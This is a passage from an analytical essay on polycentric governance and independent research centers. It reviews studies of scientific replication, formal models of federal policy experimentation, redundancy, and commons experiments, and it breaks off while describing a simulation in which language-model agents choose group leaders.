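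The stars had not obviously been blocking outsiders. In the five years before their deaths, only three of the 452 had sat on panels that review grant applications for the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which provides most of the field's funding. Another three had edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think that outsiders were reluctant to challenge a leading figure, and the increase was indeed larger where the star had been more eminent. If they are right, the outsiders were formally independent but did not act independently, a gap that the 1961 article on metropolitan government had warned about.

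The study also bears on Polanyi's claim about funders. On NIH panels, scientists judge other scientists, much as he recommended. Among subfields that had lost an especially prominent star, outsiders' output rose by about 14 percent where few of the star's collaborators had served on these panels, but did not rise where more had. An outsider whom such a panel turns down has few alternatives when one agency provides most of the money. The comparison between subfields is only a correlation, and Azoulay and colleagues did not compare the NIH with a system of many funders.

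The study also does not establish that science as a whole gained, because the newcomers might have written equally good papers in the fields they came from. It does show that a dominant figure can reduce the variety of work in a field without formal power over it.

### Independent teams and results that hold up

Citations measure attention, and scientists sometimes pay attention to false claims. Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans (2019), in *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results*, used a more direct test. They collected 51,292 published claims that a particular drug increases or decreases the activity of a particular gene. They checked these against a large set of automated experiments, counting a claim as replicated if the effect went in the published direction. Of the published claims, 55.6 percent replicated, compared with 50.3 percent under random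 matching, which succeeds about half the time because there are only two possible directions.

Most of the claims rested on a single paper, so Danchev and colleagues studied the effect of independence using 2,493 claims that several papers supported and that showed a consistent effect in the automated experiments. They measured how much the papers behind each claim shared authors, methods and references. They also measured centralization, which was high when a few people had contributed to most of the papers on a claim.

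The odds of replication were about six times as high for claims backed by the most independent sets of authors in the sample as for those backed by the least independent, and independence of methods had a similar effect. Claims from the most centralized community had roughly a third the odds of those from the least centralized. When the researchers considered all the factors together, centralization and the amount of published support accounted for most of the pattern. A claim with many supporting papers from a highly centralized community was about as likely to replicate as a claim from a single paper.

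One reason may be that papers with an author in common rarely contradict each other. Such pairs agreed on the direction of an effect 98.9 percent of the time, compared with 88.9 percent for pairs with no shared author. Ten papers from the same group of researchers can therefore look like strong evidence while adding little to what the first one showed.

Another explanation is that effects that are easy to detect attract more laboratories and also show up more often in automated experiments. Danchev and colleagues partly addressed this by adjusting for how much each effect varied across cell types, doses and durations. Replication is also an imperfect sign of truth. The mathematical model in *Scientific discovery in a model-centric framework* shows that a community can keep confirming a result without getting closer to the right answer. Laboratories may also make the same mistaken assumption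 even when they have no authors in common.

Of the studies discussed here, this one most directly supports the idea that independent centers catch errors. However, its centralized communities had a few prolific people who kept appearing across teams, rather than a director. The results therefore show what is lost when supposedly separate teams overlap too much, but not how well a single authority would do if it deliberately commissioned independent checks.

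### When there is too much to watch

Polanyi's helpers can respond to each other's moves because they can see them. With 100,000 helpers, each would miss nearly all of the others' moves. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, argued that growing fields have a similar problem. Overloaded readers make sense of new papers by relating them to famous ones, so authors learn to present their work in relation to those famous papers. New ideas also arrive so quickly that they compete for attention before any can spread.

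Chu and Evans examined about 90 million papers published between 1960 and 2014 in 241 subjects. The table gives their estimates for fields of different sizes. A paper counts as disruptive if later papers tend to cite it without citing the earlier work it built on.

| | 1,000 papers a year | 100,000 papers a year |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between one year's ranking of the 50 most-cited papers and the next year's | 0.25 | 0.74 |
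| Share of new papers that are disruptive | 49% | 13% |
| Share of new papers in the top 5% for disruption | 8.8% | 0.6% |

Papers that eventually joined the most-cited 0.1 percent typically took about nine years to get there in small fields, but less than a year in very large ones. Chu and Evans read this as a sign that scholars were no longer discovering good work gradually by following references from one paper to another.

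Polanyi may have been right that large groups of scientists have to organize themselves, but such groups don't necessarily notice their best ideas. That is a problem for anyone who thinks more centers will automatically produce more learning. Polanyi's overlapping neighborhoods offer a partial reply, because nobody has to follow an entire field if people follow their own part of it and news passes between the parts. Chu and Evans accept that progress may now happen in specialties too small for their categories to capture.

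A stable list of famous papers is also weak evidence of stagnation. The most-cited paper in molecular biology has been the same since 1982, and it describes a method for measuring protein. Biologists have discovered a great deal since then, and many of them cited it. Fields also tend to mature as they grow. The effect of size remained after Chu and Evans controlled for time, but they could not rule out other causes.

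### Independent scientists with the same tool

Scientists can also become more alike by responding sensibly to the same incentive, even if they don't defer to a star or belong to the same circle. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) looked for this effect in 41.3 million natural science papers from 1980 to 2025, in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, which *Nature* later published. They trained a language model to identify papers that used AI methods, from older machine learning to recent chatbots, and found about 311,000.

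Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who did not, received 4.84 times as many citations, and became leaders of research projects 1.37 years sooner. To measure the range of topics, Hao and colleagues represented each paper as a point in a space where papers on similar subjects lie close together, then compared how much of the space equal-sized samples of AI papers and other papers covered. The AI papers covered 4.63 percent less. Papers that cited the same AI paper were 22 percent less likely to cite each other.

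Hao and colleagues found that AI use was concentrated where data were plentiful, and was almost unrelated to a topic's funding priority or earlier impact. Nobody had to direct scientists to these topics, because researchers who want to use AI need data and are likely to go where the data are. The fall in mutual citation is perhaps more worrying than the narrowing, because it suggests people working on the same problem were paying less attention to each other. In Polanyi's terms, more helpers had gathered around one part of the puzzle, and fewer were looking at what their neighbors had done.

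The narrowing is small and may have another explanation. AI papers made up only 0.75 percent of the total, and the measure compares them with the rest. Any group of papers that share a method might cover less ground than papers chosen without regard to method. Comparing AI with another popular technique would help show whether the narrowing is specific to AI. Hao and colleagues also acknowledge that they could not fully establish cause and effect.

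Other studies suggest the opposite. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) found that papers using AI tended to be more novel and more cited, although this depended on how researchers used it. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, studied AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. After its release, basic research on proteins whose structure had been unknown grew by 15 to 40 percent relative to research on proteins whose structure was already known. AlphaFold gave scientists information about proteins that had been hard to study, so in this case a shared tool led them to spread out their research. Early-stage drug developers had not yet made the same shift.

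## Formal models of when many experimenters beat one

Suppose ten towns all need a better way to dispatch ambulances, and nobody knows which of many ideas will work. Trying one idea costs 5 and succeeds with probability 0.2. Once every town has copied it, a successful idea is worth 10 to each town, or 100 in total. For simplicity, assume that all trials run at the same time with independent results, that every town sees the results and can copy a success for free, and that a second success adds no value.

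With *n* trials, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.8ⁿ, so the expected net gain is 100(1 − 0.8ⁿ) − 5*n*. The first trial adds 0.2 × 100 = 20 to the expected benefit. The second matters only if the first fails, so it adds 0.8 × 20 = 16. Each further trial adds 80 percent of what the previous one did, so the seventh adds 5.2 and the eighth adds 4.2. Since each trial costs 5, the towns would do best with seven.

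Left to themselves, the towns run no trials. A town that pays for the first trial bears the whole cost of 5 but receives only a tenth of the benefit, or 0.2 × 10 = 2. Economists call the result free-riding, because each town waits for another to pay for a trial so that it can copy any success.

If the towns merged into three equal centers, a success would be worth 33.3 to each. A center paying for a trial could expect to gain 6.7 from the first, 5.3 from the second and 4.3 from the third. The third would return less than it costs, so the three centers would run two trials between them. A single center that receives the full 100 would want to run all seven, but if it insists on the same policy everywhere, it can try only one idea.

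| Arrangement | Value of a success to each center | Trials | Expected net gain to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| One center, free to vary its policy | 100 | 7 | 44 |
| Two equal centers | 50 | 4 | 39 |
| Three equal centers | 33.3 | 2 | 26 |
| One center that insists on one policy | 100 | 1 | 15 |
| Ten equal centers | 10 | 0 | 0 |

A flexible single center therefore does best, followed by a few centers, then a rigid single center, and ten centers do worst. This ranking depends on the assumptions. If the rigid center has to pay 5 in each of the ten towns to try its one policy, the trial costs 50 for an expected benefit of 20, so the center tries nothing. If a single center can wait, it can try one idea at a time and stop at the first success. That takes five attempts on average and leaves a net gain of 75, which is higher than the net gain from seven simultaneous trials. Running trials in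 parallel is mainly worth the extra cost when delay does a lot of harm.

### Why a national government may innovate more

In 1932 the US Supreme Court justice Louis Brandeis wrote that "a single courageous State may, if its citizens choose, serve as a laboratory" without risk to the rest of the country. *Risk Taking and Reelection* (Rose-Ackerman, 1980) began the formal study of this idea by considering whether politicians have any reason to experiment. A governor whose experiment fails may lose office, and one who waits can copy whatever works. Later authors describe the paper's model differently. Strumpf (2002), in *Does Government Decentralization Increase Policy Innovation?*, describes politicians whom voters reward for outperforming their neighbors, but who do not respond strategically to them. Cai and Treisman (2007), in *Political decentralization and policy experimentation*, credit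 the model with showing that uncoordinated local governments can free-ride and waste effort by duplicating each other's trials.

Strumpf built a model with two regions and two periods. In each period a region either keeps its existing policy, whose payoff everybody knows, or tries a new one. The new policy's payoff varies randomly from period to period, so a trial gives only partial information about its underlying payoff. A correlation, ρ, measures how similar the policy's underlying payoffs are in the two regions. When the regions decide for themselves, each considers only its own payoff. A national government considers both payoffs but has to impose the same policy on both regions.

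In this model, the national government experiments more than the regions do whenever ρ exceeds a positive threshold. If the regions are very similar, each can learn almost as much from its neighbor's trial as from its own, so each is tempted to wait. The same similarity makes the national government more willing to experiment, because a policy that suits one region will probably suit the other. The threshold falls as the number of regions grows, so with more "laboratories" the national government experiments more than the regions do over a wider range of ρ. Even good news about a policy can reduce total experimentation, because once the policy is clearly worthwhile for one region, that region is certain to try it and its neighbor can stop experimenting.

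Adding a second untested policy can reverse the result. Each region will see the outcome of its neighbor's trial anyway, so it may learn more by trying the other policy. Self-interest then leads the regions to run a useful variety of experiments without anyone planning it.

Strumpf also considered governors who hope to win higher office by outperforming their neighbors. This competition encourages experiments if voters reward the most successful new policy, but discourages them if voters reward the best current results, whether from a new policy or an old one, because the existing policy is usually more likely to do well in the short run. The Ostroms hoped that residents who compared neighboring governments would put pressure on those that lagged behind. By Strumpf's reasoning, such comparisons could also make officials more cautious.

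More experimentation is not always better, though. Strumpf measured experimentation by the number of regions trying the new policy in the first period, and found that the national government might experiment too much or too little. It may have to test a policy in a region that the policy will probably harm, just to find out whether it works in another.

### National governments that can run pilots

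In Strumpf's model, the national government treats all regions alike. This assumption matters a great deal, and Strumpf defended it by arguing that the US Constitution reserves some powers to the states, that voters may resist when their region gets the least promising experiment, and that a national government may struggle to evaluate many policies at once.

Cai and Treisman thought the assumption was unrealistic and gave examples from highly centralized countries. A 2003 survey counted well over 100 policy pilots in the United Kingdom in the previous five years. They included payments in 15 areas to students who stayed in school, and anti-smoking programs in 26 areas. One concern in the survey was that the government might run out of untouched test sites. In the 1970s the Soviet leadership let Georgia try Hungarian-style farm management. Production rose sharply, and in 1982 the Soviet Union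 created similar organizations nationwide. The Soviet case in particular looks like institutional learning by a single center.

Cai and Treisman therefore let the national government choose a different policy for each district. In their model, national and local politicians differ mainly in whose votes they need. The country has three equal districts. A local candidate must please the voters of one district, while a national candidate can win with two and ignore the third.

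In one of their illustrations, a success is worth 1 in each of two periods, and a failure means a loss of 2 in the first. If the chance of success is 45 percent, a district that runs a trial can expect to lose 0.65 in the first period (0.45 × 1 − 0.55 × 2). In the second period it repeats a success or goes back to the old policy, for an expected gain of 0.45. Its expected loss over both periods is 0.2, so no district will run a trial for its own benefit alone.

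The value of a trial to the whole country depends on how well the policy works when other districts copy it:

- If copying brings half the original benefit, each of the other two districts can expect to gain 0.225. The three districts together gain 0.25, and local governments miss this opportunity.
- If copying brings a tenth of the benefit, the other two can expect to gain only 0.045 each, and the three together lose 0.11. But those two districts still come out ahead, and they form a majority.

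In the second case, a national candidate can win votes elsewhere by running a trial in the third district. The national government runs one trial on average in both cases. That is the right number in the first case and too many in the second. More generally, Cai and Treisman found that local elections lead to too few trials, or at best the right number. National elections nearly always lead to at least as many trials as local ones, and often to too many. As the number of districts grows, the expected number of local trials approaches a fixed limit, while the national government keeps adding test sites.

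They also found that local governments may all try the same idea if it looks more promising than the others, whereas a national government would assign different ideas to different places. In Strumpf's model, regions tried different policies without central direction because the two new policies looked equally good. Free-riding seems to produce variety only if no single idea is the obvious favorite.

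These results don't settle the argument in favor of national governments. Cai and Treisman treated every government as a single actor that keeps its promises and sees outcomes accurately, whereas Vincent Ostrom's main complaint about hierarchies was that subordinates distort what their leaders see. Cai and Treisman acknowledged that local officials may know their districts better and carry out trials more faithfully, but left this out to isolate the effect of elections. Their model also supports an argument for local authority that has little to do with learning. A district that controls its own policy can refuse to be a test site for everyone else.

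### How the difficulty of a problem matters

*Decentralization and the Search for Policy Solutions* (Kollman, Miller and Page, 2000) uses mathematical and computational models to study how well organizations search for solutions, leaving elections aside. In these models, the subunits of a federated organization search in parallel and then combine what they have found. The benefits of this approach rise and then fall as the problem gets harder.

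The ambulance example gives a rough idea of why. If each idea has a 90 percent chance of working, running ten trials instead of one raises the chance of finding a solution by only 10 percentage points, because one trial would probably have been enough. If each has a 20 percent chance, the gain is 69 points. At 1 percent, the gain is less than 9 points, because all ten trials will probably fail. Kollman and colleagues' models are richer because their subunits can build on each other's partial solutions. The models also compare the subunits with a more sophisticated central organization, which has an advantage on very hard problems.

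Cai and Treisman objected that even the most centralized state can tell its agents to search in parallel, so the comparison is between two strategies available to a single center. They are right that a center could do this, but whether it would depends on its incentives and on whether its leaders would put up with ten subordinates following ten different approaches. Kollman and colleagues' result is probably most useful as a guide to which problems deserve many independent attempts, whoever organizes them.

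### Trials that neighbors cannot use

In all of these models, the worst a free-riding government can do is wait. Callander and Harstad's *Experimentation in Federal Systems* (2013) found that governments might also deliberately make their own experiments less useful to keep their neighbors from free-riding on them.

Their model has two districts with somewhat different preferences. One might prefer a health reform with more redistribution, and the other a reform that relies more on markets. Each district first picks a policy, represented as a point on a line. It then decides whether to pay for an experiment that may raise the quality of that policy. Finally, it sees both districts' results and adopts either its own policy or its neighbor's. The further a policy lies from a district's ideal, the less the district benefits from adopting it.

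The two districts would do best together if each chose a policy a little closer to the other's ideal, since a success would then be easier to share. When the districts are moderately similar, each instead moves its policy away from its neighbor's, even past its own ideal, so that the neighbor will not want to copy it and has to experiment too. When they are very similar, a district would have to move its policy too far from its own ideal to keep the neighbor from free-riding, so only one of them experiments.

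Callander and Harstad also considered a national government that doesn't interfere during the trials and then imposes one of the two policies on both districts. If only one policy has succeeded, the government picks it. Otherwise the national median voter decides. Forcing both districts to adopt the same policy is wasteful after the trials. But each district knows beforehand that it may have to adopt the other's policy, which can give it a stronger reason to experiment and less reason to move its own policy away from the other's.

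The table applies their formulas to one of their numerical examples, in which an experiment costs 0.25 and succeeds a third of the time. I set the districts' ideal policies 0.3 apart.

| | Distance between the two policies | Expected payoff to each district |
|---|---|---|
| Best for the two districts together | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| Each district decides for itself | 0.83 | 0.18 |
| National government imposes one policy afterwards | 0.56 | 0.21 |

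Harmonization recovers only a small part of what the districts lose, and only under narrow conditions. With two districts, it can help only if each experiment is more likely to fail than to succeed, and in this example only if the ideal policies lie less than about 0.35 apart. With more districts, it soon stops helping. If each trial succeeds a fifth of the time, as in the ambulance example, Callander and Harstad found that five or more districts always do better without it. When several other districts are experimenting, one of them will probably succeed, and a district that expects to have a neighbor's successful policy imposed on it has less reason to experiment itself.

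### Whether everyone should see the results

The ambulance example assumed that all the towns could see every result, which also lets them free-ride. Callander and Harstad found that districts can be better off if they capture only part of the value of a neighbor's success. With the numbers in the table, the best share is about 84 percent, just low enough that both districts experiment without having to move their policies apart.

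Renault, Solan and Vieille (2025), in *Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs*, went further and hid each player's results from the other. Two players take turns choosing between a safe option and a risky one, and a single success proves that the risky option is good. If both see every result, they give up too soon. If each sees only the other's choices, they experiment at least as long. In equilibria where the players do not randomize, they run at least the ideal number of trials and at most twice that number before giving up. A player who keeps choosing the risky option may have had a success, so the other stays hopeful. A player whose trials have failed therefore has a reason to continue, because doing so may persuade the other to keep trying too.

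More trials do not necessarily lead to more learning. Suppose the three centers in the ambulance example could not see or copy each other's results. Each would run two trials, making six in total instead of two, but each success would benefit only one center, and the total net gain would fall from 26 to 6. Ten separate towns would still run none, because secrecy does not make a trial more valuable to the town that pays for it. The Ostroms' case for public information still holds despite this objection, although publishing results does not by itself give anyone a reason to produce them.

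A more promising approach is to share results only with those who help produce them. Barnea, Schlisselberg and Mansour (2026), in *Collaborating in Multi-Armed Bandits with Strategic Agents*, designed such a scheme for participants who repeatedly face the same choices, such as hospitals comparing treatments. Each hospital first proves which treatment it used. Those that followed the joint plan then exchange their results, and the others lose access. If hospitals exchanged results before providing proof, one could use the familiar treatment, collect everyone else's results and leave.

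No hospital can gain by breaking these rules if the others follow them, and the group learns almost as fast as if everyone cooperated fully. The scheme needs no payments or binding contracts, but the hospitals must be able to verify treatments and results and keep them from outsiders. Towns would find secrecy harder, since their laws are public and journalists can report on how well they work. Barnea and colleagues also point out that other outcomes are just as stable. One participant may do all the exploring and publish everything while the rest copy, or each may work alone.

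### Overlap as a backup

Several authorities with power over the same problem can be useful even if none of them learns anything from the others. The political scientist Martin Landau made this argument in 1969 with a story about an airliner. After an emergency landing, he asked the pilot how the plane had landed with a damaged rudder, and the pilot said that he had compensated with other features of the aircraft. Landau called an airliner "a very redundant system", and thought that this made it reliable and adaptable. He argued that government agencies need some duplication for the same reason, although administrative reformers tended to treat it as waste.

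If three units fail independently, each 10 percent of the time, all three will fail together only 0.1 percent of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). But suppose that half of each unit's failures are what engineers call common-cause failures, in which one shared cause disables all three units at once. That cause occurs 5 percent of the time. The chance that all three fail for separate reasons is tiny by comparison, so they fail together about 5 percent of the time, roughly fifty times as often as before.

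| Number of units | All fail, no shared cause | All fail, a tenth of failures shared | All fail, half of failures shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.8% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.07% | 5.01% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 1.01% | 5.00% |

The middle column is realistic for machines. *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy* (Jones, 2025), a presentation from NASA's Ames Research Center, puts the typical share of failures that have a common cause at a tenth. Adding spare units cannot bring the risk below that of the shared cause, so a fourth identical unit adds almost nothing. Jones recommended using different technologies and manufacturers, and avoiding shared control, power or location. Nobody has a comparable figure for governments, but three water authorities that rely on one river or one consultant have the same kind of weakness.

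Units can also fail together because one failure causes the next. *Redundancy Killers*, a paper on safety analysis, distinguishes this from failure through a shared external cause, such as a drought that empties the reservoirs of all three water authorities. In the first kind of failure, one authority may run dry and draw on its neighbor, whose reservoir then empties too. The connections that let one authority help another can also spread failure, so a backup needs enough spare capacity to meet the extra demand.

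Shared causes are just as damaging to experiments. If seven towns hire the same consultant and run seven copies of one trial, their chance of success is 20 percent, compared with 79 percent for seven independent trials. The seven copies cost 35 in total and have an expected benefit of 20.

### Who pays and how much the trials differ

The models give little reason to want more centers for their own sake. An additional center helps when it tries something that no other center would have tried, but adding centers also shrinks each one's share of the benefits, which weakens its incentive to experiment.

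Sharing the cost makes more difference. If the ten towns split the cost of each trial equally, every town pays 0.5 for the first one and expects to gain 2. All of them would agree to seven trials, the same number a flexible single center would choose. The expected net gain rises from 0 to 44, even though there are still ten centers. Strumpf showed that a tax could have a similar effect by making a region that doesn't experiment pay a neighbor that does. In Callander and Harstad's model, districts that have to pay for copying a success can reach the best outcome without harmonization.

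Someone has to enforce such payments, since each town would prefer the other nine to pay. The planner who sets Strumpf's tax also has to know the policy's costs and likely benefits, which are hard to know before anyone has tried it. Real grant programs are cruder. When the US government reformed welfare in the 1990s, it switched from grants that grew with a state's own spending to fixed grants. Strumpf thought this might discourage expensive experiments, because a state would have to pay the whole extra cost. But the reform also removed much of the slow process of applying for permission to experiment, which should encourage experiments.

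Variety matters too, but too much of it makes results hard to interpret. When luck affects the outcome, two towns that try the same policy learn more about it than one would. Twelve fishing villages might do better to test four kinds of net in three villages each than to test twelve kinds once each. Somebody has to coordinate such a design, but they don't have to govern all the villages. Wiseman and Owen, in *Federal Laboratories of Democracy*, place policy experiments on a continuum, according to their rigor and which levels of government design and run them. A national agency could plan and fund the comparison while leaving each local government free to refuse, which would keep some of the strengths of a flexible center.

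### When people disagree about success

All of these models assume that people can recognize a successful experiment. Strumpf gives each region a single payoff, and Cai and Treisman assume that voters within each district want the same thing. Callander and Harstad allow districts to prefer different policies, but everyone in their model still agrees on which experiments succeeded.

Success is often less clear in public policy. A lower speed limit may save lives but make journeys longer, so two towns can accept the same figures and still disagree about whether the trial succeeded. If only five of the ten towns in the ambulance example would consider a result an improvement, a success is worth 50 instead of 100, and the best number of trials falls from seven to four.

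A single center has to decide whose standard to use before it can choose the best policy. If it measures only deaths, towns that care more about travel time will get a policy they consider a failure. Separate centers can each apply their own standard to the same evidence. The comparisons between national and local governments mostly leave out this advantage. Disagreement about standards also makes learning harder for outsiders to detect, because a town that doesn't copy its neighbor's speed limit may have ignored the results, or it may have studied them and wanted something else.

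## Experiments in which people or AI agents choose their institutions

If two towns disagree about what a speed limit is for, trying both limits won't settle which is better. Laboratory researchers mostly avoid this problem by paying participants, so that success means earning more money. They can then test parts of the Ostroms' argument separately: whether people can agree on better rules, whether they move to groups that have them, and whether the threat of members leaving restrains a leader.

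### A shared resource that overuse destroys

Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, studied whether people keep agreements about a shared resource when no outside authority enforces them. In their game, eight players each receive 10 or 25 tokens every round. They can put each token in a safe market, where it always earns 5 cents, or in the shared resource, where it earns 23 cents minus a quarter of a cent for every token the group puts there.

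The group earns the most when its players put a total of 36 tokens in the resource, where each token earns 14 cents. But a player who adds another token keeps everything it earns, while the other seven players bear most of the fall in returns. If all the players consider only their own earnings, they will put in 64 tokens, which earn 7 cents each. That gives them about 40 percent of the most they could gain over the safe market, and at 72 tokens they would gain nothing over it.

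Without communication, players with 10 tokens each achieved 37 percent of the possible gain, according to Elinor Ostrom's *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons*. Players with 25 tokens could do more damage, and ended up slightly worse off than if they had left the resource alone. In both versions, players invested more until the return fell sharply, cut back, and invested more again once it recovered. They adjusted to one another, as Polanyi's rods do, but kept overinvesting.

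The researchers then let players talk before each round in some sessions and pay a fee to fine another player in others. Finally, they brought back experienced players and let each group decide whether to have fines, how large to make them, and how much everyone should invest. The table gives the results for players with 25 tokens.

| Condition | Share of the possible gain | After subtracting fees and fines |
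|---|---|---|
| No discussion and no fines | −3% | −3% |
| Discussion before every round | 62% | 62% |
| Researchers' fines, no discussion | 39% | No improvement |
| One discussion, then researchers' fines | 85% | 69% |
| Groups that agreed on their own fines (4 of 6) | 93% | 90% |
| Groups that failed to agree (2 of 6) | 56% | – |

Most of these figures come from the 1999 article, and the 90 percent from Elinor Ostrom's Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States* (2010).

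When players with 10 tokens could talk, they achieved close to 100 percent of the possible gain and broke their agreements only 5 percent of the time. Nobody could enforce a promise, so discussion should have made no difference if the players cared only about money. They could see that someone had cheated but not who. Complaints such as "some scumbucket is investing more than we agreed upon" often changed the cheater's behavior.

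Fines without discussion achieved much less. Players mostly fined those who had invested too much, but some who had been fined took revenge on people they suspected of fining them. *The Hard Problem of Cooperation* helps explain this by distinguishing the power to punish from an institution in Elinor Ostrom's sense, which also requires shared rules about when to use that power. Discussion gave the players a chance to agree on such rules.

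The 93 percent figure somewhat overstates how well self-government worked, because it leaves out the two groups that failed to agree. All six groups averaged about 81 percent, slightly less than the groups that talked once and then used the researchers' fines. The six groups did better only after the cost of fines is subtracted. If the two groups without an agreement spent nothing on fines, the six averaged about 79 percent, compared with 69 percent under the researchers' fines. The players who wrote their own rules rarely broke them, so they had little to punish. They were also more experienced, which may account for some of the difference.

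Writing the rules also tested whether people would cooperate, since everyone in a group benefits from a good system of fines whether or not they helped design it. *Appropriating the Commons* shows that a simple model can reproduce the main results of such experiments if some players tend to reciprocate both good and bad treatment. People who care only about their own earnings might therefore do much worse with the same freedom to make rules.

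Ostrom's lecture also describes an experiment that Juan-Camilo Cardenas, John Stranlund and Cleve Willis ran in Colombia with villagers who depended on natural resources. The villagers decided how much time to spend harvesting from a forest. In five villages they could discuss this with each other, while in five others the researchers imposed the best possible limit and gave each person a 1 in 16 chance of being inspected each round. The villagers under the imposed limit harvested more than those who could talk. This is evidence against a distant authority with few inspectors, which is a common arrangement, but stricter inspection might have reversed the result.

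These experiments support one step in the Ostroms' argument, that people who suffer under a bad rule can often agree on a better one. They do not compare many centers of decision with one, because each group governed itself alone and could not copy another group's rules. The players also had equal numbers of tokens and the same reason to want a high return. In a real fishery, the owner of a large boat and a family fishing for its dinner may disagree about what the rules should protect, and discussion may clarify their disagreement without resolving it.

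### Moving to a group with penalties

Players in the common-pool game could change their rules but could not leave. Gürerk's *Endogenous Institution Choice in Social Dilemmas* (2007) describes an experiment in which participants repeatedly chose between two groups. Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach first published the experiment in 2006. In both groups, members decided how much to contribute to a joint project that benefited everyone in the group, including those who gave nothing. Only one group let members reward or punish each other.

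Most participants avoided the group with penalties at first. Some who did join were strongly inclined to cooperate, contributed a lot and punished free-riders harshly. The punishment was expensive for everyone involved, but contributions rose and the group eventually became the more profitable of the two. By the end, the overwhelming majority of participants had left the group without penalties for the one with them, and nearly all of them contributed everything they had. The threat of punishment was by then enough, so they seldom had to carry it out.

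The original experiment had only 84 participants, in seven populations of 12. Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues repeated it with 1,008 people in seven laboratories (*The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*, 2023). In five of the laboratories, the result met every criterion the researchers had set in advance.

Gürerk's later experiments separated rewards from punishments. A group with only punishments did as well as one with both. In a group with only rewards, contributions began fairly high, then fell to a low level. Contributors tended to reward other contributors, which did little to change free-riders' behavior. People did not foresee this. When Gürerk let team leaders choose between the two methods, almost all began with rewards, but most ended up with punishments.

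In another variation, which comes closer to institutional learning, Gürerk told new participants how the group with punishments had performed in an earlier experiment. They were less reluctant to join such a group than participants who weren't told, reached full cooperation sooner, and spent less on punishment. They had learned from other people's trial, as the Ostroms hoped towns would. But they were about to play exactly the same game, an advantage towns rarely have.

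Unlike the ten towns in the ambulance example, the early cooperators also took on the burden of making a new institution work, and later arrivals shared the benefits. A few people willing to do this may be enough to start an experiment that self-interest alone would prevent.

Because participants could switch between two sets of rules, nearly all of them ended up under the better one. If the game had then changed so that punishment did more harm than good, almost nobody would have been trying an alternative. Competition among centers can therefore use up the variety it depends on.

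The researchers also made exit unusually easy. Participants could change groups without giving up a home or a job, and the group they chose could not refuse them. States can refuse to admit foreigners, and some have refused to let their own citizens leave. The researchers wrote the general rules and enforced them without difficulty, so we cannot infer from the experiment whether independent states could write and enforce such rules for each other. Participants also chose between two institutions that the researchers had already designed, rather than founding their own.

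### How large a leader's group can become

In both experiments, members policed one another. Larger organizations usually have leaders, who can exploit the people they are supposed to serve. *The Delegation Dilemma* (Mukhopadhyay, Filos-Ratsikas and Danassis, 2026) models how the threat of exit might restrain leaders.

In the main case, a group has a fixed cost κ in each round, which its *m* members, including the leader, split equally. Someone who stays independent pays the full κ. Joining therefore saves money, but each follower also loses ℓ by giving up control over their own decisions. A group is attractive if κ/*m* + ℓ is no more than κ, so *m* must be at least κ/(κ − ℓ).

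Mukhopadhyay and colleagues set κ at 1 and ℓ at 0.6. A follower in a group of two pays 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1 per round, which is worse than paying 1 alone. In a group of three, a follower pays 0.93. A group therefore needs at least three members to be worth joining, and followers pay less as it grows, as long as its leader is honest.

A dishonest leader can take an amount *d* from a follower in every round. Followers cannot leave until a period of *L* rounds is over, when an exploited follower notices and leaves with probability α. If one follower leaves a group of *m*, the leader's share of the fixed cost κ rises from κ/*m* to κ/(*m* − 1). The increase, κ/[*m*(*m* − 1)], shrinks quickly as the group grows. It is a sixth of the fixed cost in a group of three and 1/870 of it in a group of 30.

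The interaction continues after each round with probability δ, so the leader gives less weight to later losses. The threat of exit deters exploitation if

*m*(*m* − 1) ≤ ακδᴸ / [*d*(1 − δᴸ)].

The largest *m* that satisfies this is the largest accountable group. With *d* = 0.4, δ = 0.99, *L* = 5 and certain exit (α = 1), the right-hand side is about 48.5, so the largest accountable group has seven members, because 7 × 6 = 42 is below that limit and 8 × 7 = 56 is above it.

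Comparing the leader's gains and losses makes the same result easier to see. A leader who exploits one follower for a whole period gains an expected 1.96. The table gives the leader's expected loss if that follower leaves and nobody takes the empty place.

| Group size | Follower's cost per round under an honest leader | Leader's loss from one permanent departure |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.10 | 47.55 |
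| 3 | 0.93 | 15.85 |
| 7 | 0.74 | 2.26 |
| 8 | 0.73 | 1.70 |
| 14 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| 30 | 0.63 | 0.11 |

Groups must therefore have three to seven members to be both attractive and accountable. If 30 people all want to belong to such a group, they must form between five and ten groups. Four would be too few, since four groups of seven hold only 28 people. A single group of 30 would be the cheapest, but its leader would have almost no reason to be honest.

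The range of workable group sizes depends heavily on how reliably and how soon exploited followers leave. If they leave only half the time, the largest accountable group falls from seven to five. If they have to stay for 20 rounds instead of five, it falls to three. With ℓ at 0.8 and *d* at 1, no size works, because a group must have at least five members to be attractive but no more than four to be accountable. Dividing people among more leaders cannot solve that.

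In the model, many centers are necessary because a leader with too many followers can do without some of them. This argument differs from the one about experiments, because nobody in the model tries a new policy or learns from a neighbor.

Monitoring and elections could also make larger groups accountable. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues cite an experiment in which Chilean fishers often formed a single group when monitoring was cheap, but many smaller ones when they had no monitoring. They also cite experiments in which groups elected a representative to make decisions for them and could later replace one who performed badly. Followers in the model, however, cannot vote a leader out or agree to leave together.

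The model describes a club or cooperative better than it describes most companies. In the model, a leader who loses a follower loses only one contribution to a fixed cost, which matters less as the group grows. A company that loses a customer loses everything that customer would have paid. A large company may not notice the loss, but the loss does not shrink with size in the way the model requires.

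### Thirty AI agents choosing their leaders

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues tested the model in ten simulations, each with 30 agents running on GPT-6 Luna, a small language model from OpenAI. They prompted every agent to maximize its own total payoff and used the neutral term "alternative treatment" for exploitation. Each simulation lasted 20 periods of five rounds and used the costs and probabilities from the example above.

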